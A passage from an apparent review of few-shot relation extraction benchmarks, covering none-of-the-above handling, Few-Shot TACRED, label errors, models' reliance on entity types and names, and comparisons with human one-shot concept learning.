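Changing the subject matter lowered scores substantially in 2019, but it was the easier of the two problems, and the leaderboard also shows the biomedical gap shrinking quickly. By August 2020 the two best entries had reached 80.11% and 80.04% in the 1-shot test, and one of them scored 92.58% in the 5-shot test. These scores are about eight points below BERT-PAIR's 1-shot accuracy on Wikipedia and level with its 5-shot accuracy.

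### Queries that fit none of the classes

A prototypical network always picks one of its classes, so if half of the queries belong to none of them, at least half of its answers will be wrong. Gao and colleagues first tried treating "none of the above" (NOTA) as a sixth class, with its own support examples drawn from other relations. With one example per class, this helped only a little. Sentences about birthplaces, rivers and record labels have nothing in common except that they fall outside the episode's other five classes, so their embeddings are scattered and their average represents none of them.

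BERT-PAIR handles NOTA without any examples of it. For each pair of query and support sentence, BERT gives two scores, one for "same relation" and one for "different relation". The model then works as follows:

1. The score of each relation is the average "same" score over its K examples.
2. The score of NOTA is the lowest average "different" score among the N relations.
3. A softmax turns these N + 1 scores into probabilities, and the highest one wins.

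The second step picks out the relation that is hardest to rule out. The NOTA score is high only if the query looks different from every relation, including the most similar one. Here are made-up scores for two queries in the episode with capital_of, member_of and birth_name:

| | "Same" scores | "Different" scores | NOTA score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler joined the Swedish academy | 0, 3, −1 | 4, 1, 5 | 1 | member_of (83%) |
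| Euler was born in Basel | 0.5, −1, 0 | 3, 4, 3.5 | 3 | NOTA (87%) |

The table below gives the accuracy of two BERT models in 5-way 1-shot episodes on Wikipedia sentences as the share of none-of-the-above (NOTA) queries grows. Models that allow for NOTA were trained on episodes in which half the queries were NOTA.

| | 0% NOTA | 15% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network, ignoring NOTA | 80.68 | 67.92 | 58.22 | 40.64 |
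| Prototypical network, NOTA as a sixth class | 81.65 | 70.02 | 61.08 | 45.94 |
| BERT-PAIR, ignoring NOTA | 88.32 | 73.60 | 63.00 | 43.99 |
| BERT-PAIR with the NOTA score | 76.73 | 77.67 | 78.49 | 80.31 |

BERT-PAIR's accuracy hardly changes with the none-of-the-above (NOTA) rate. But when every query has an answer, having the option to say "none" lowers its accuracy by nearly 12 points, because the model sometimes chooses "none" wrongly.

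The last row also implies a false alarm rate for BERT-PAIR, the share of NOTA queries for which it reports a relation. It gets 76.73% of the queries right when none are NOTA. To average 80.31% when half are, it must get about 84% of the NOTA queries right, which leaves a false alarm rate of 16%. (The same two rates predict 77.8% and 78.9% for the middle columns, close to what Gao and colleagues measured.) That rate looks tolerable when half of the queries are NOTA, but when nearly all of them are, most of the relations BERT-PAIR reports would be false alarms.

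### Sampling queries at their natural rate

Sabo and colleagues argued that even a 50% share of "none of the above" (NOTA) queries was unrealistically low. They also objected that every NOTA query in FewRel 2.0 states a proper relation, drawn from the same small set of test relations as the right answers. In ordinary text, many pairs of names have no particular relation, and others have one from the training data or one that nobody has defined. A sentence may even state a target relation, but between names other than the marked pair. Real relations also vary in frequency, and real sentences often refer to people as "he" or "the director", whereas FewRel mostly uses proper names.

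Rather than collect new sentences, they devised a way of turning an ordinary labelled dataset into a few-shot one and applied it to TACRED, where nearly 80% of the roughly 106,000 sentences have the label "no relation" and the rest state one of 41 relations. The conversion has three steps:

1. Divide the relations into 25 for training, 6 for tuning and 10 for testing, and keep the original division of the sentences.
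2. In each part, change the label of every sentence whose relation belongs to another part to NOTA.
3. To make a test episode, draw five of the ten test relations and K examples of each. Then draw the query at random from all the remaining test sentences, whatever their labels. If its label isn't one of the five, the right answer is NOTA.

FewRel chooses a relation first and then a sentence that states it, so every query has an answer. Few-Shot TACRED chooses the sentence first, whether or not it states one of the relations being tested. Of its 15,509 test sentences, 804 (5.2%) state one of the ten test relations. Each episode covers only five of the ten, so on average 2.6% of queries have an answer among them, and the other 97% or so are "none of the above" (NOTA). That percentage follows from how rarely the relations occur in the test sentences, not from a design choice, and it would be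 higher with a larger collection of text or a narrower question.

The best model that Sabo and colleagues tested reached an F1 of 12.39 in 5-way 1-shot episodes and 30.04 in 5-way 5-shot episodes. On FewRel 2.0, with "none of the above" as the correct answer for half the queries, the same model design scored 75.22 and 80.06 respectively.

### One threshold or many

The simplest way to add a NOTA option to a metric-based model is to have it answer "none" when the query's similarity to every class falls below a threshold θ. Sabo and colleagues showed why this places strict requirements on the embedding.

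Consider first what a perfect classifier needs when there is no NOTA option. Every query must be more similar to any support set of its own class than to any support set of another class:

sim(query, own class) > sim(query, other class)

This compares two similarities for the same query, so classes can differ in how tightly they cluster. With a threshold, the condition becomes

sim(query, own class) > θ > sim(query, other class)

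and θ is the same number for every query. The least typical member of the most varied class must still be more similar to its own class than the two most easily confused classes are to each other.

Suppose an embedding has one compact relation and one varied one, with these similarities:

| Query from | Lowest similarity to own class | Highest similarity to another class |
|---|---|---|
| The compact relation | 90 | 70 |
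| The varied relation | 50 | 30 |

Without NOTA, this embedding classifies every query correctly, since 90 is more than 70 and 50 is more than 30. With NOTA, no single threshold θ avoids errors. To accept the varied relation's queries, θ has to be below 50. But suppose a query from the compact relation appears in an episode that contains its look-alike, at similarity 70, but not the compact relation itself. The right answer is NOTA, and the model gives it only if θ is above 70. For a single threshold to work, training would have to push the compact relation and its look-alike much further apart, although the model can already tell them apart.

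Sabo and colleagues proposed representing NOTA by a point in the embedding space, which the model learns during training along with everything else. At test time the point competes like any other class, and the query goes to whichever is nearest. The condition is now

sim(query, own class) > sim(query, NOTA point) > sim(query, other class)

The middle term differs from query to query, so each query in effect has its own threshold. If the NOTA point has a similarity of 80 to queries from the compact relation and 40 to queries from the varied one, there are no mistakes with the embedding in the table.

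This may not be easier to learn, because every text also has to lie in the right position relative to the NOTA point, so Sabo and colleagues tested it experimentally. They also tried a version with several NOTA points that uses only the one nearest to the query. All the models in the table use BERT, and the scores are F1 in 5-way episodes. The FewRel 2.0 columns use Wikipedia sentences from the tuning relations, and half the queries are NOTA.

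| NOTA method | FewRel 2.0, 1-shot | FewRel 2.0, 5-shot | Few-Shot TACRED, 1-shot | Few-Shot TACRED, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-PAIR | 71.85 | 75.43 | 10.19 | – |
| One threshold | 73.34 | 78.89 | 6.87 | 13.57 |
| One NOTA point | 75.00 | 79.20 | 8.38 | 18.38 |
| Several NOTA points | 75.22 | 80.06 | 12.39 | 30.04 |

(BERT-PAIR has no 5-shot score on Few-Shot TACRED because it ran out of memory. It has to process the query again with each of the 25 examples, and TACRED's sentences are long.)

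On FewRel 2.0, the four methods score within five points of one another. On Few-Shot TACRED, the method that uses several NOTA points scores nearly twice as high as the one that uses a threshold when given one example per class, and more than twice as high when given five. How a method represents NOTA seems to matter most when nearly everything is NOTA, as one would expect.

The advantage of several points over one may come from their starting positions rather than their number. Sabo and colleagues tried between 1 and 20 points and found that F1 differed by less than one percentage point. They also started the single point at a random position, but the several points at the average embeddings of real training sentences. When they started several points at random positions, the model used only one of them.

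A learned point still has a weakness, because NOTA means something different in every episode. A sentence about someone's child is NOTA when the episode covers spouses and employers, but a correct match when the next episode covers children. *RAPL* (2023), which extracts relations across whole documents, therefore adjusts the NOTA points for each task. It searches the support texts for entity pairs with none of the target relations, and picks those that are close to a general NOTA point and far from the target relations' prototypes. Research on NOTA is still fairly thin. *Few-shot Open Relation Extraction with Gaussian Prototype and Adaptive Margin* (2024) counts BERT-PAIR as the first method for the problem and notes that there is much less work on text than on images. *Aligning Instruction Tasks Unlocks Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Relation Extractors* (2023) attributes large language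 models' early weakness at relation extraction largely to their failure to recognise NOTA.

### What a high NOTA rate does to F1

Much of the fall in scores would happen even if the classifier didn't get any worse. Take a classifier that finds 80% of the queries with a target relation and calls the rest NOTA. On NOTA queries, it raises a false alarm 4% of the time. Run it on 10,000 queries at each of two NOTA rates:

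| | 50% NOTA | 97.5% NOTA |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with a target relation | 5,000 | 250 |
| Found | 4,000 | 200 |
| NOTA queries | 5,000 | 9,750 |
| False alarms | 200 | 390 |
| Precision | 95.2% | 33.9% |
| Recall | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| F1 | 87 | 48 |
| Accuracy | 88.0% | 95.6% |

The classifier behaves identically in both columns, but its F1 falls from 87 to 48. In the first column, false alarms are rare compared with the 4,000 correct finds. In the second, there are 39 times as many NOTA queries as target queries, so false alarms outnumber correct finds by almost two to one. Accuracy rises to 95.6%, but always answering "none" would score 97.5%.

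To get its F1 back to 87, the classifier could raise only 10 false alarms in 9,750 NOTA queries, about one in a thousand. That is very hard for a model with one example of each relation, which is why respectable scores on FewRel 2.0 don't carry over. On FewRel 2.0, BERT-PAIR got 77% of target queries right and raised false alarms on 16% of NOTA queries. If 97.5% of queries were NOTA, those rates would give an F1 of about 19, on the same Wikipedia sentences where its accuracy was 80%.

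A model can adapt by training at the new NOTA rate and answering "none" more often, which lowers recall. Alam, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Realistic Few-Shot Relation Extraction*, reran the model with several NOTA points on Few-Shot TACRED and measured a precision of 15.11% and a recall of 8.47% with one example. In 10,000 queries, the model would report about 21 relations correctly and 119 wrongly. Its false alarm rate is only around 1%, well below the 4% in the worked example, but it misses more than nine in ten of the relations present. So the high NOTA rate explains only part of the low scores, because the model is also bad at recognising relations.

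### Separating the causes

Few-Shot TACRED differs from FewRel 2.0 in several ways, and Sabo and colleagues tried to measure the effect of each difference separately, using the model with several NOTA points.

Scores fall partly because there is less training data. Few-Shot TACRED has 8,163 labelled training examples of relations, far fewer than FewRel. When Sabo and colleagues cut FewRel's training data to the same size, F1 on FewRel 2.0 fell by 5 points with one example per relation and by 1.5 points with five examples.

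The none-of-the-above (NOTA) rate mattered far more. Training and testing on FewRel at 97.5% NOTA instead of 50% removed 33 points of the gap between the two tests in the 1-shot setting and 35 in the 5-shot setting. The model then scored roughly 42 (1-shot) and 45 (5-shot) on FewRel's clean Wikipedia sentences, compared with 12.39 and 30.04 on Few-Shot TACRED.

The results for entity types are harder to interpret. Sabo and colleagues took two samples of Few-Shot TACRED with the same size and mix of relations. One had only named entities, as in FewRel, and the other also had pronouns and common nouns. With five examples, the model scored 33.48 on names alone and 18.74 on the mixture, so pronouns and common nouns seem to make the task much harder. But with one example, it scored lower on names alone (6.65) than on the mixture (9.03).

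Sabo and colleagues conclude that these differences account for much of the gap, especially with five examples. Adding the separate effects would be a mistake, because each control changed one factor while holding the others fixed, and the factors probably interact. It's still fair to say that the NOTA rate explains more than half of the fall in the 1-shot setting and about two thirds in the 5-shot setting.

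The same model reached only 61.19 in 5-shot episodes even when its training data covered the test relations. Since it didn't have to learn these relations from a few examples, its 39-point shortfall from a perfect score must come from the NOTA rate, the difficulty of the sentences, the limits of BERT, or the labels themselves.

### How many of the labels are wrong?

Crowd workers labelled TACRED through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. When the creators of the dataset checked 300 labels, they judged 93.3% of them correct. But agreement between workers was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.54. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.)

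Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020), in *TACRED Revisited*, ran 49 relation classifiers and had trained linguists recheck the tuning and test sentences that at least half of the classifiers got wrong, plus a control group that at least 39 got right. The linguists changed the labels of 49.9% of the test sentences in the first group and 8.9% of the controls. For instance, a crowd worker had recorded Havana as Alan Gross's city of residence because a sentence reported his arrest at the airport there. Another had found no family relation between Benjamin Chertoff and Michael Chertoff in a sentence that calls them cousins.

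The linguists changed about 1,000 of the 15,509 test labels, which raised the average F1 of the 49 models from 62.1 to 70.1 without any change to the models. On the test sentences, the linguists agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.87, but with the crowd at only 0.55.

Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, had crowd workers relabel the entire TACRED collection, using entry tests and hidden control questions to screen out careless workers. The new labels differed from the originals in 23.9% of sentences, and about three quarters of the changes went from "no relation" to some relation. Three existing models gained 14.3 F1 points on average when trained and tested on the new labels, and the best, SpanBERT, rose from 69.7 to 85.3.

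Some of the 23.9% reflect changed definitions rather than mistakes, however. Stoica and colleagues merged relations that a single sentence can't distinguish, such as being a member of an organisation and being a subsidiary of it, and widened "headquarters" to include any branch office. They created a relation for pronouns that refer back to the same person, as in "Holly shows off her jewellery", which had been labelled inconsistently. Such sentences make up nearly 10% of TACRED, so this decision alone could explain a large share of the changes. They also dropped about 14,000 sentences in which the marked name was only part of the full name.

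Part of the gain in F1 may also be a base-rate effect, because the new labels reduced the share of "no relation" from 79.6% to 63.2%. The classifier in the worked example (80% recall, 4% false alarms) would gain about 4 F1 points from that change alone. On the relations whose definitions hadn't changed, SpanBERT scored 75.0 with the old labels and 84.9 with the new ones, a gain of 10 points instead of 16.

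More recent models show the same pattern. *Transformer Enhanced Relation Classification* (Jing, Cui and Huang, 2025) trained RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, on ordinary TACRED. The model scored 74.84 on the original test labels, 83.09 on the version that Alt and colleagues corrected, and 91.53 when it was trained and tested on the fully relabelled version. For models with plenty of training data, bad labels lower scores by roughly 8 to 10 points.

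Few-Shot TACRED uses the original labels, and errors in them could distort scores more there, partly because only 250 of every 10,000 queries are labelled with one of the five relations. Suppose that 1% of the queries labelled NOTA really state one of those relations. In 10,000 queries, a perfect reader would find all 250 labelled relations and about 97 more that would be scored as false alarms, giving an F1 of 84.

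The other reason is that the support set can contain wrong labels. The figures that Alt and colleagues give imply that the linguists changed about a fifth of the test labels that named a relation, though in a few cases they only added a second label. If the ten relations in the few-shot test are typical, there is about a one in three chance (0.8⁵) that the linguists would accept the labels of all five support examples in a 5-way 1-shot episode. One wrong label matters less when each relation has five examples, which may partly explain why scores rise so steeply from one example to five.

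None of this comes close to explaining a score of 12, but it does mean that the realistic maximum is below 100 and unknown.

### Other realistic tests

TACRED might be an unusually bad collection, so it helps to look at others. Alam and colleagues applied a slightly generalised version of the same conversion to two more: NYT29, from the *New York Times*, and WIKIDATA, from Wikipedia. They compared six methods and a baseline that looks only at entity types. The baseline picks the relation of a support sentence whose entity types match the query's, such as a person and a city, choosing at random if several match. Otherwise it outputs "none". The table gives F1 in 5-way episodes.

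| Method | TACRED, 1-shot | TACRED, 5-shot | NYT29, 1-shot | NYT29, 5-shot | WIKIDATA, 1-shot | WIKIDATA, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity types only | 10.73 | 10.67 | 18.03 | 18.17 | 4.64 | 4.38 |
| Several NOTA points | 10.85 | 27.73 | 29.00 | 21.12 | 9.74 | 19.83 |
| Fine-tuned sentence pairs | 11.10 | 18.42 | 12.40 | 22.26 | 7.26 | 6.94 |
| Soft-matching rules | 24.78 | 34.59 | 15.44 | 19.84 | 5.06 | 12.50 |

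No method does best in every setting. On TACRED with one example, the NOTA-point model and the sentence-pair model did no better than a program that uses only the types of the two names in the sentence. On NYT29, the NOTA-point model did worse with five examples than with one.

The soft-matching method starts from a grammatical rule, the shortest path of words that connects the two names in the support sentence. Sentences almost never match such a rule exactly, so on TACRED with one example, strict matching had a recall of only 3%, with 51% precision. When a sentence doesn't match exactly, the soft version uses a neural network to score how closely it fits the rule. This raised recall to 20% and lowered precision to 33%, which more than quadrupled F1.

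The labels behind these scores have their own problems. NYT29 and WIKIDATA were labelled automatically by distant supervision, and nobody checked the labels by hand as Han and colleagues did for FewRel. Alt and colleagues cite a check of similar *New York Times* data in which about 31% of such labels were wrong. The original NYT29 collection also had no sentences labelled "no relation", so its NOTA queries are sentences about other known relations. Sabo and colleagues had criticised FewRel 2.0 for the same feature.

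Alam and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on 30 sentences from each collection, which is too few to give a reliable score. The soft-matching rules, for example, scored 66.67 on the TACRED sample but 24.78 on the full test.

Scores can also vary widely without any NOTA queries. Brody, Wu and Benton (2021), in a paper also called *Towards Realistic Few-Shot Relation Extraction*, took models that were about 95% accurate in FewRel's 5-way 5-shot episodes and tested them on a task closer to searching a collection. They pooled 50 sentences from each of FewRel's 16 tuning relations, 800 in all. For each relation, the model averaged five examples into a prototype and ranked the pool by similarity to it. With RoBERTa as the encoder, the share of the top 50 sentences that expressed the relation was 99.4% for the constellation a star belongs to, 50.8% for spouses and 36.2% for "part of".

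Random episodes hide this because they seldom include similar relations together. With 16 relations to draw from, a 5-way episode that includes spouses also includes children only 27% of the time (4 chances in 15), whereas a search always has to tell the two apart. The errors tend to depend on the types of the two names, as the entity-type baseline suggests.

### Nobody has scored people on Few-Shot TACRED

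Sabo and colleagues give no human score for their test, and neither do Alam and colleagues or the later work that uses it. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Answer Lies Within*, used people only to rate the explanations that language models gave for their answers. Chakma and colleagues list the published 1-shot scores since 2021, which rose from 12.4 to 24.8 before language models raised them as high as 39.4, but they compare these scores only with one another. FewRel 2.0 has no human score either. The human score of 92.22% applies only to the original FewRel, so the gap between models and people on these tests has not been measured.

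It's hard to guess what F1 people would score, because it depends heavily on their false alarm rate, which the FewRel test did not measure. If people found 92% of the target relations, as they did on FewRel, and raised false alarms on 1% of the NOTA queries, their F1 would be about 80. If they raised false alarms on 4%, it would be 53. Either score would be well above the models' scores, but 53 is closer to those of the best language models than most people would expect.

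People would also lose points because annotators disagree about the labels. When trained linguists relabelled the hard and control sentences, their kappa with the original labels was 0.55, even though they had the official guidelines and had practised on 500 sentences. Someone with one example of each relation would have much less guidance. Guo and colleagues found that language models without relation names often choose the wrong level of detail, for example by confusing the city of a company's headquarters with the country. People would have to guess too, because the example sentence doesn't show which one the annotators meant.

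Measuring the human score at 97.5% NOTA would take a very long test. People probably answered 90 questions in FewRel's 5-way test, and at this rate only about two of those would have an answer other than "none". Getting 90 that do would take roughly 3,600 questions, each with five example sentences to read first. A shorter test could include a much larger share of target queries, measure people's recall and false alarm rate separately, and calculate the F1 those rates imply at 97.5% NOTA. But people who expect an answer half the time may be more inclined to see one than people who expect it once in forty questions, so the shorter test could overstate both rates.

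## Why is one example often enough for a person and not for a model?

With one example sentence per relation, people labelled about nine in ten FewRel queries correctly. Pretrained models have reached that score, but their mistakes on harder tests suggest they often match sentences by something other than the relation.

### Matching the types of the names

Sabo and colleagues read 50 episodes of Few-Shot TACRED in which their model had wrongly reported a relation. About 97% of the queries in this news test are "none of the above" (NOTA). Each relation had one example, so in every mistake the model had matched the query to a single sentence. In all 50 cases, the two sentences had the same pair of entity types. Both might mention a person and a place, for example, but one gives the city where someone died and the other the state where someone lives. In some cases the query stated no relation.

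The same thing happened with whole relations. Of ten pairs of relations that the model mixed up, eight had matching entity types. The other two involved the school someone attended, where the model confused an organisation with a location, which is an easy mistake because a school is both.

Matching entity types is a sensible first step because it quickly rules out most wrong answers, and people presumably do it too. It isn't enough on its own, because most sentences that link a person to a place don't state where the person died.

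The relations that the model missed were harder to explain. Sabo and colleagues read 50 of those episodes and found no pattern, so they drew 100,000 episodes and looked for statistical differences. About 2,600 of the queries had an answer among the five relations. The model found the answer 15.68% of the time when the two names came in the same order in the query and the example, and 10.95% of the time when the order was reversed. A reader would hardly notice the difference between, for example, "Newton was president of the Royal Society" and "the Royal Society elected Newton president".

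They also compared 300 episodes in which the model found the relation with 300 in which it missed. On average, the query and the correct example shared 17% of their combined distinct words in the successful episodes and 12% in the failures. For sentences of 20 distinct words each, that is about six shared words instead of four.

Both effects are small compared with the overall failure rate. Even with the names in the same order, the model missed 84% of the relations. Most likely, it doesn't identify which wording in a single example expresses the relation, and relies on types and shared words instead.

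### Relations between the same kinds of things

A model that relies on entity types should do worst on relations that have the same entity types as other relations. Brody, Wu and Benton found this pattern in a ranking test, where the encoder RoBERTa was nearly perfect on constellations and poor on spouses. Of the 50 sentences it ranked closest to the "spouse" examples, 50.8% were about spouses, 41.2% about mothers and 8% about children, which are all relations between two people.

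People would probably make some of the other mistakes too. When the target was a body of water near a place, 48.2% of the retrieved sentences were about bridges or roads and the rivers they cross. The model also confused "part of" with two relations that are special cases of it. But hardly anyone would mistake a sentence about a man's mother for one about his wife.

A standard FewRel episode seldom exposes this weakness. Suppose a model recognises only that a query links two people, and then guesses among whichever of the three family relations the episode includes. With 16 relations to draw from, 52% of the 5-way episodes that include "spouse" include neither of the other two, so the model would get those right. It would label 75% of the spouse queries correctly in 5-way episodes and 51% in 10-way episodes. With all 16 relations as candidates, it would get 33%, and RoBERTa's 50.8% in the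 ranking test is not very far above that.

In *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness*, a review by the group behind FewRel, Han, Gao and colleagues (2020) found that accuracy dropped sharply when they put more relations into each episode, and also when they hand-picked five relations with similar meanings instead of drawing five at random. They suspect that few-shot models overfit to simple cues in the text.

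Training on FewRel does little to discourage models from relying on entity types because, as Brody and colleagues note, its training set lacks easily confused relations. A model can therefore get a low training loss from types alone. Changing the training data made a significant difference, but changing how the model embeds a sentence, including hiding the names, did not.

They added TACRED's relations about people to FewRel's training relations, and tested the model on TACRED's relations about organisations, which it had never trained on. The scores are the percentage of the top 50 sentences that state the right relation:

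| Relation tested | FewRel training only | With relations about people added |
|---|---|---|
| Date an organisation was founded | 72.6 | 74.8 |
| Date it was dissolved | 50.6 | 57.3 |
| City of its headquarters | 59.6 | 84.4 |
| State of its headquarters | 68.2 | 92.4 |

Brody and colleagues conclude that the harder training forced the model to use more than entity types. The date relations are the better test of this, because telling a founding from a dissolution depends on the words around the date. Scores on those relations improved by only 2 and 7 points. To separate a headquarters city from a headquarters state, the model may need only to recognize that Boston is a city and Ohio a state, which is a finer kind of type matching. The added relations included a person's city and state of birth, so the model was trained on that distinction.

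### Names as a shortcut

Types are not the only thing a model can get from the names. Peng and colleagues trained BERT on TACRED with plenty of labelled examples and varied what it received as input:

| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole sentence with the names | 68.3 |
| Whole sentence, names replaced by their types | 68.6 |
| Sentence with the names hidden | 57.0 |
| The two names only | 46.6 |
| The two types only | 27.7 |

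Replacing names with their types, such as "Natalie Hagemo" with "person", did not lower the model's score, so most of the information it uses from a name in a full sentence is the type. But without the rest of the sentence, the model scores nearly 19 points higher when given the names than when given only the types. Part of the difference comes from associations it learned with particular names during training. For example, when a test sentence described a woman born in Washington state, the model answered that she lived there, because "Washington" had appeared in the training data only in sentences about someone's state of residence.

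Some of this reliance on names is reasonable. Peng and colleagues examined a tenth of the errors that BERT made only when the names were hidden. In 31% of them, even a person could hardly have identified the relation without the names. In another 27%, hiding the names had made the sentence ambiguous, for example because a name could have been a city or a country. In the remaining 42%, the wording was clear but BERT still got the relation wrong. One sentence described a man as "Nicaraguan deputy to the Central American Parliament", and BERT predicted no relation between the man and the parliament. When it gets such sentences right with the names visible, it may be relying on the names.

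Names also become much less useful when the subject changes. In FewRel's 5-way 1-shot test, BERT's accuracy from the two names alone fell from 70.1% to 31.6% on biomedical sentences, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. When the names were hidden and the wording was visible, accuracy fell much less, from 86.6% to 68.3%.

In their review, Han and colleagues go further and argue that models can learn more from names than from text. On Wiki80, a set of 80 relations from Wikipedia, their BERT model scored 76.3% with only the names and 73.4% with only the surrounding text. Peng and colleagues found the opposite ranking on the same data, with 78.1% from names and 81.0% from text. Still, names alone gave over three-quarters accuracy in both studies, which is high for a choice among 80 relations.

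### How people narrow a category

People are good at seeing relations that two things share, even when their parts differ. The psychologist Dedre Gentner points out that most people judge AA to be more like BB than like AC. AA and BB have no letters in common, but each repeats a single letter. A program that counted shared letters would choose AC, because it also contains an A.

Noticing a relation in one example doesn't settle how broad the class is. If the example is Newton's presidency of the Royal Society, the class might be membership of learned societies, membership of any organisation, or leadership. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, studied the same problem in children learning words. A child who hears an adult call a Dalmatian named Max a "dog" could take the word to mean Dalmatians, dogs, animals, spotted things, or all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's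 horse.

Their answer is a formula for the probability of each candidate meaning h after n examples:

P(h | examples) ∝ P(h) × (1 / size of h)ⁿ

P(h) is the prior, which measures how plausible the meaning was before any examples. The other factor applies only if h includes every example (otherwise the probability is zero), and it favours small classes. If an example is drawn at random, each member has a probability of 1/10 in a class of 10 and 1/100 in a class of 100. Each further example multiplies the smaller class's advantage by 10. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle.

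Suppose a narrow class contains 10 sentences about membership of learned societies, and a broad class contains 100 sentences about membership of any organisation, including those 10. Both classes are equally plausible at first. After one sentence about a learned society, the probability of the narrow class is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01) = 0.91. After three, it is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.000001) = 0.999. The broad class is still possible, but it would require a suspicious coincidence, since three random draws from it would all be about learned societies only once in a thousand tries.

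People seldom start out neutral, and the prior matters most when examples are few. The table gives the probability that the broad class is the right one, first with equal priors and then with the broad class 20 times as plausible at the start:

| Examples, all about learned societies | Equal priors | Broad class favoured 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 67% |
| 2 | 1% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2% |

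With one example, the decision depends mostly on the prior, but three examples nearly settle it whatever the prior was. This assumes the examples are chosen at random. If a teacher picked three learned societies because no other organisation came to mind, their similarity would not be evidence, and the probabilities should not change.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the idea on 22 students. A puppet who spoke another language showed them one or three photographs of something called, say, a "fep", and they picked out the other feps from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. The table gives the percentage of matching photographs that they chose, averaged over the three kinds of object, with Dalmatians as the illustration:

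| Examples of a "fep" | Other Dalmatians | Other dogs | Other animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 96 | 76 | 9 |
| Three Dalmatians | 95 | 16 | 1 |
| A Dalmatian, a terrier and a mutt | – | 91 | 4 |
| A Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig | 94 | 91 | 87 |

After seeing one Dalmatian, most students guessed that the word meant "dog", the level at which people usually name animals. After two more Dalmatians, they chose other dogs 16% of the time, down from 76%, although the extra examples also fit the meaning "dog". Three- and four-year-olds who did the task with real toys also adjusted their guesses to how varied the examples were.

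A prototypical network can't narrow a class in this way, because it represents the class by the average of its examples, which discards their spread. Two examples at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) give the prototype (0, 0), and so do two examples at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), so the network treats the tight class and the loose one identically. A matching network widens a class with each extra example, because the example adds votes for that class and can only make it more likely to win. This matters little when every query belongs to one of the classes, but much more when most queries are NOTA and the model has to judge where a class ends.

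Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, call the evidence that the size principle is a law of human thought "far from conclusive". People may also treat extra examples differently depending on the task. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, begin by noting that psychologists' leading models of how people sort items into categories and how they extend a single category make qualitatively different predictions.

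### One handwritten character

The best-known comparison of people and machines learning from single examples uses handwriting. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, collected 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems and recorded the pen strokes. They showed 40 people an unfamiliar character and asked them to find it among 20 characters from the same alphabet in someone else's handwriting. People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, compared with 95% for random guessing. This may overstate human error, since the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate.

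Lake and colleagues also built a model that treats a character as a small program for drawing it, made of strokes, pieces of strokes and the ways in which they join. Given one image, the model searches for programs that could have produced it. It then scores each candidate by how well those programs can redraw it. In Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, the same researchers ran a prototypical network on the original test. The table gives error rates after training on 30 background alphabets and after training on only five:

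| | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | – |
| Drawing-program model | 3.3% | 4.0–4.3% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 13.5% | 22.3–24.0% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 29.3–30.8% |

(The ranges come from two different choices of five alphabets.)

The networks' scores depend heavily on background data, while the drawing-program model's scores barely change with it. Five alphabets are also closer to what most people know. The prototypical network's error rate falls to 4.0% in an easier version of the test, where the 20 characters come from different alphabets and rotated copies of the training characters count as extra classes. Much of the published work on these characters uses that version, and the near-perfect scores for matching networks come from it.

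The drawing-program model started with more knowledge than the networks, so the table doesn't prove that it draws better inferences from an example. Lake and colleagues built in the fact that characters consist of pen strokes, and trained the model on recordings of people drawing, while the networks got only images. When they removed what the model had learned from the background characters about how examples vary, errors rose from 3.3% to 11.0%. Allowing only one stroke per character, with no parts to combine, raised them to 14.0%. Both changes removed general knowledge about characters without changing the one example.

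A network can also make up for missing knowledge with more data. After training on rotated and distorted copies of the characters, a network that repeatedly compares two images had a 1.5% error rate on the same-alphabet test, below the human rate. Without such data, the drawing-program model held the record until the network described in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) beat both that model and people.

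### Better inference or more knowledge?

People may do so well with one example because they draw better conclusions from it, or because they already know so much that the example only has to point to something familiar. Xu and Tenenbaum's formula has a factor for each, and neither is enough alone. A learner who found every possible set of objects equally plausible would always prefer the smallest set that fits, which contains only the examples, and so would never generalise. A learner with good priors but no way to weigh the evidence could learn nothing from seeing two more Dalmatians after the first.

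With a single example, though, the prior should largely determine which class a learner infers, as the table with the learned societies shows. The experiments with people fit this, since the students who learned "fep" already had the concepts of a dog and a Dalmatian and were only attaching a word to one of them. The labellers on FewRel similarly knew what a capital or a university was. The size principle also can't easily explain why people find AA closer to BB than to AC. With 26 letters, there are 26 pairs of identical letters and 26 pairs that begin with A, so the two classes are the same size. People seem to start with a preference for relations.

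The evidence from text also points mostly to prior knowledge. With the same labelled training data, BERT was about 17 points more accurate than the convolutional network of 2018 on FewRel's 1-shot tuning episodes. The two used the example in almost the same way, but BERT was larger and had already been trained on a great deal of text. Popovič and Färber's 2026 result fits too, since a linear classifier, about the simplest kind of learner, did well on FewRel when its input was the internal signals of a large language model.

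Knowledge can also reduce the reliance on names. On biomedical sentences with the names hidden, Peng and colleagues raised BERT's 5-way 1-shot accuracy from 68.3% to 74.5% by pretraining it on Wikipedia sentences grouped by relation. The pretraining labels did not include the biomedical relations, so the model had learned something more general about how wording expresses a relation.

But knowledge isn't the only factor. On Few-Shot TACRED, Sabo and colleagues roughly doubled the F1 of the same pretrained BERT by replacing its single similarity threshold with several learned none-of-the-above (NOTA) points. So the decision rule makes a large difference when a model has to judge where a class ends, and the size principle would predict that people have an advantage in that judgement.

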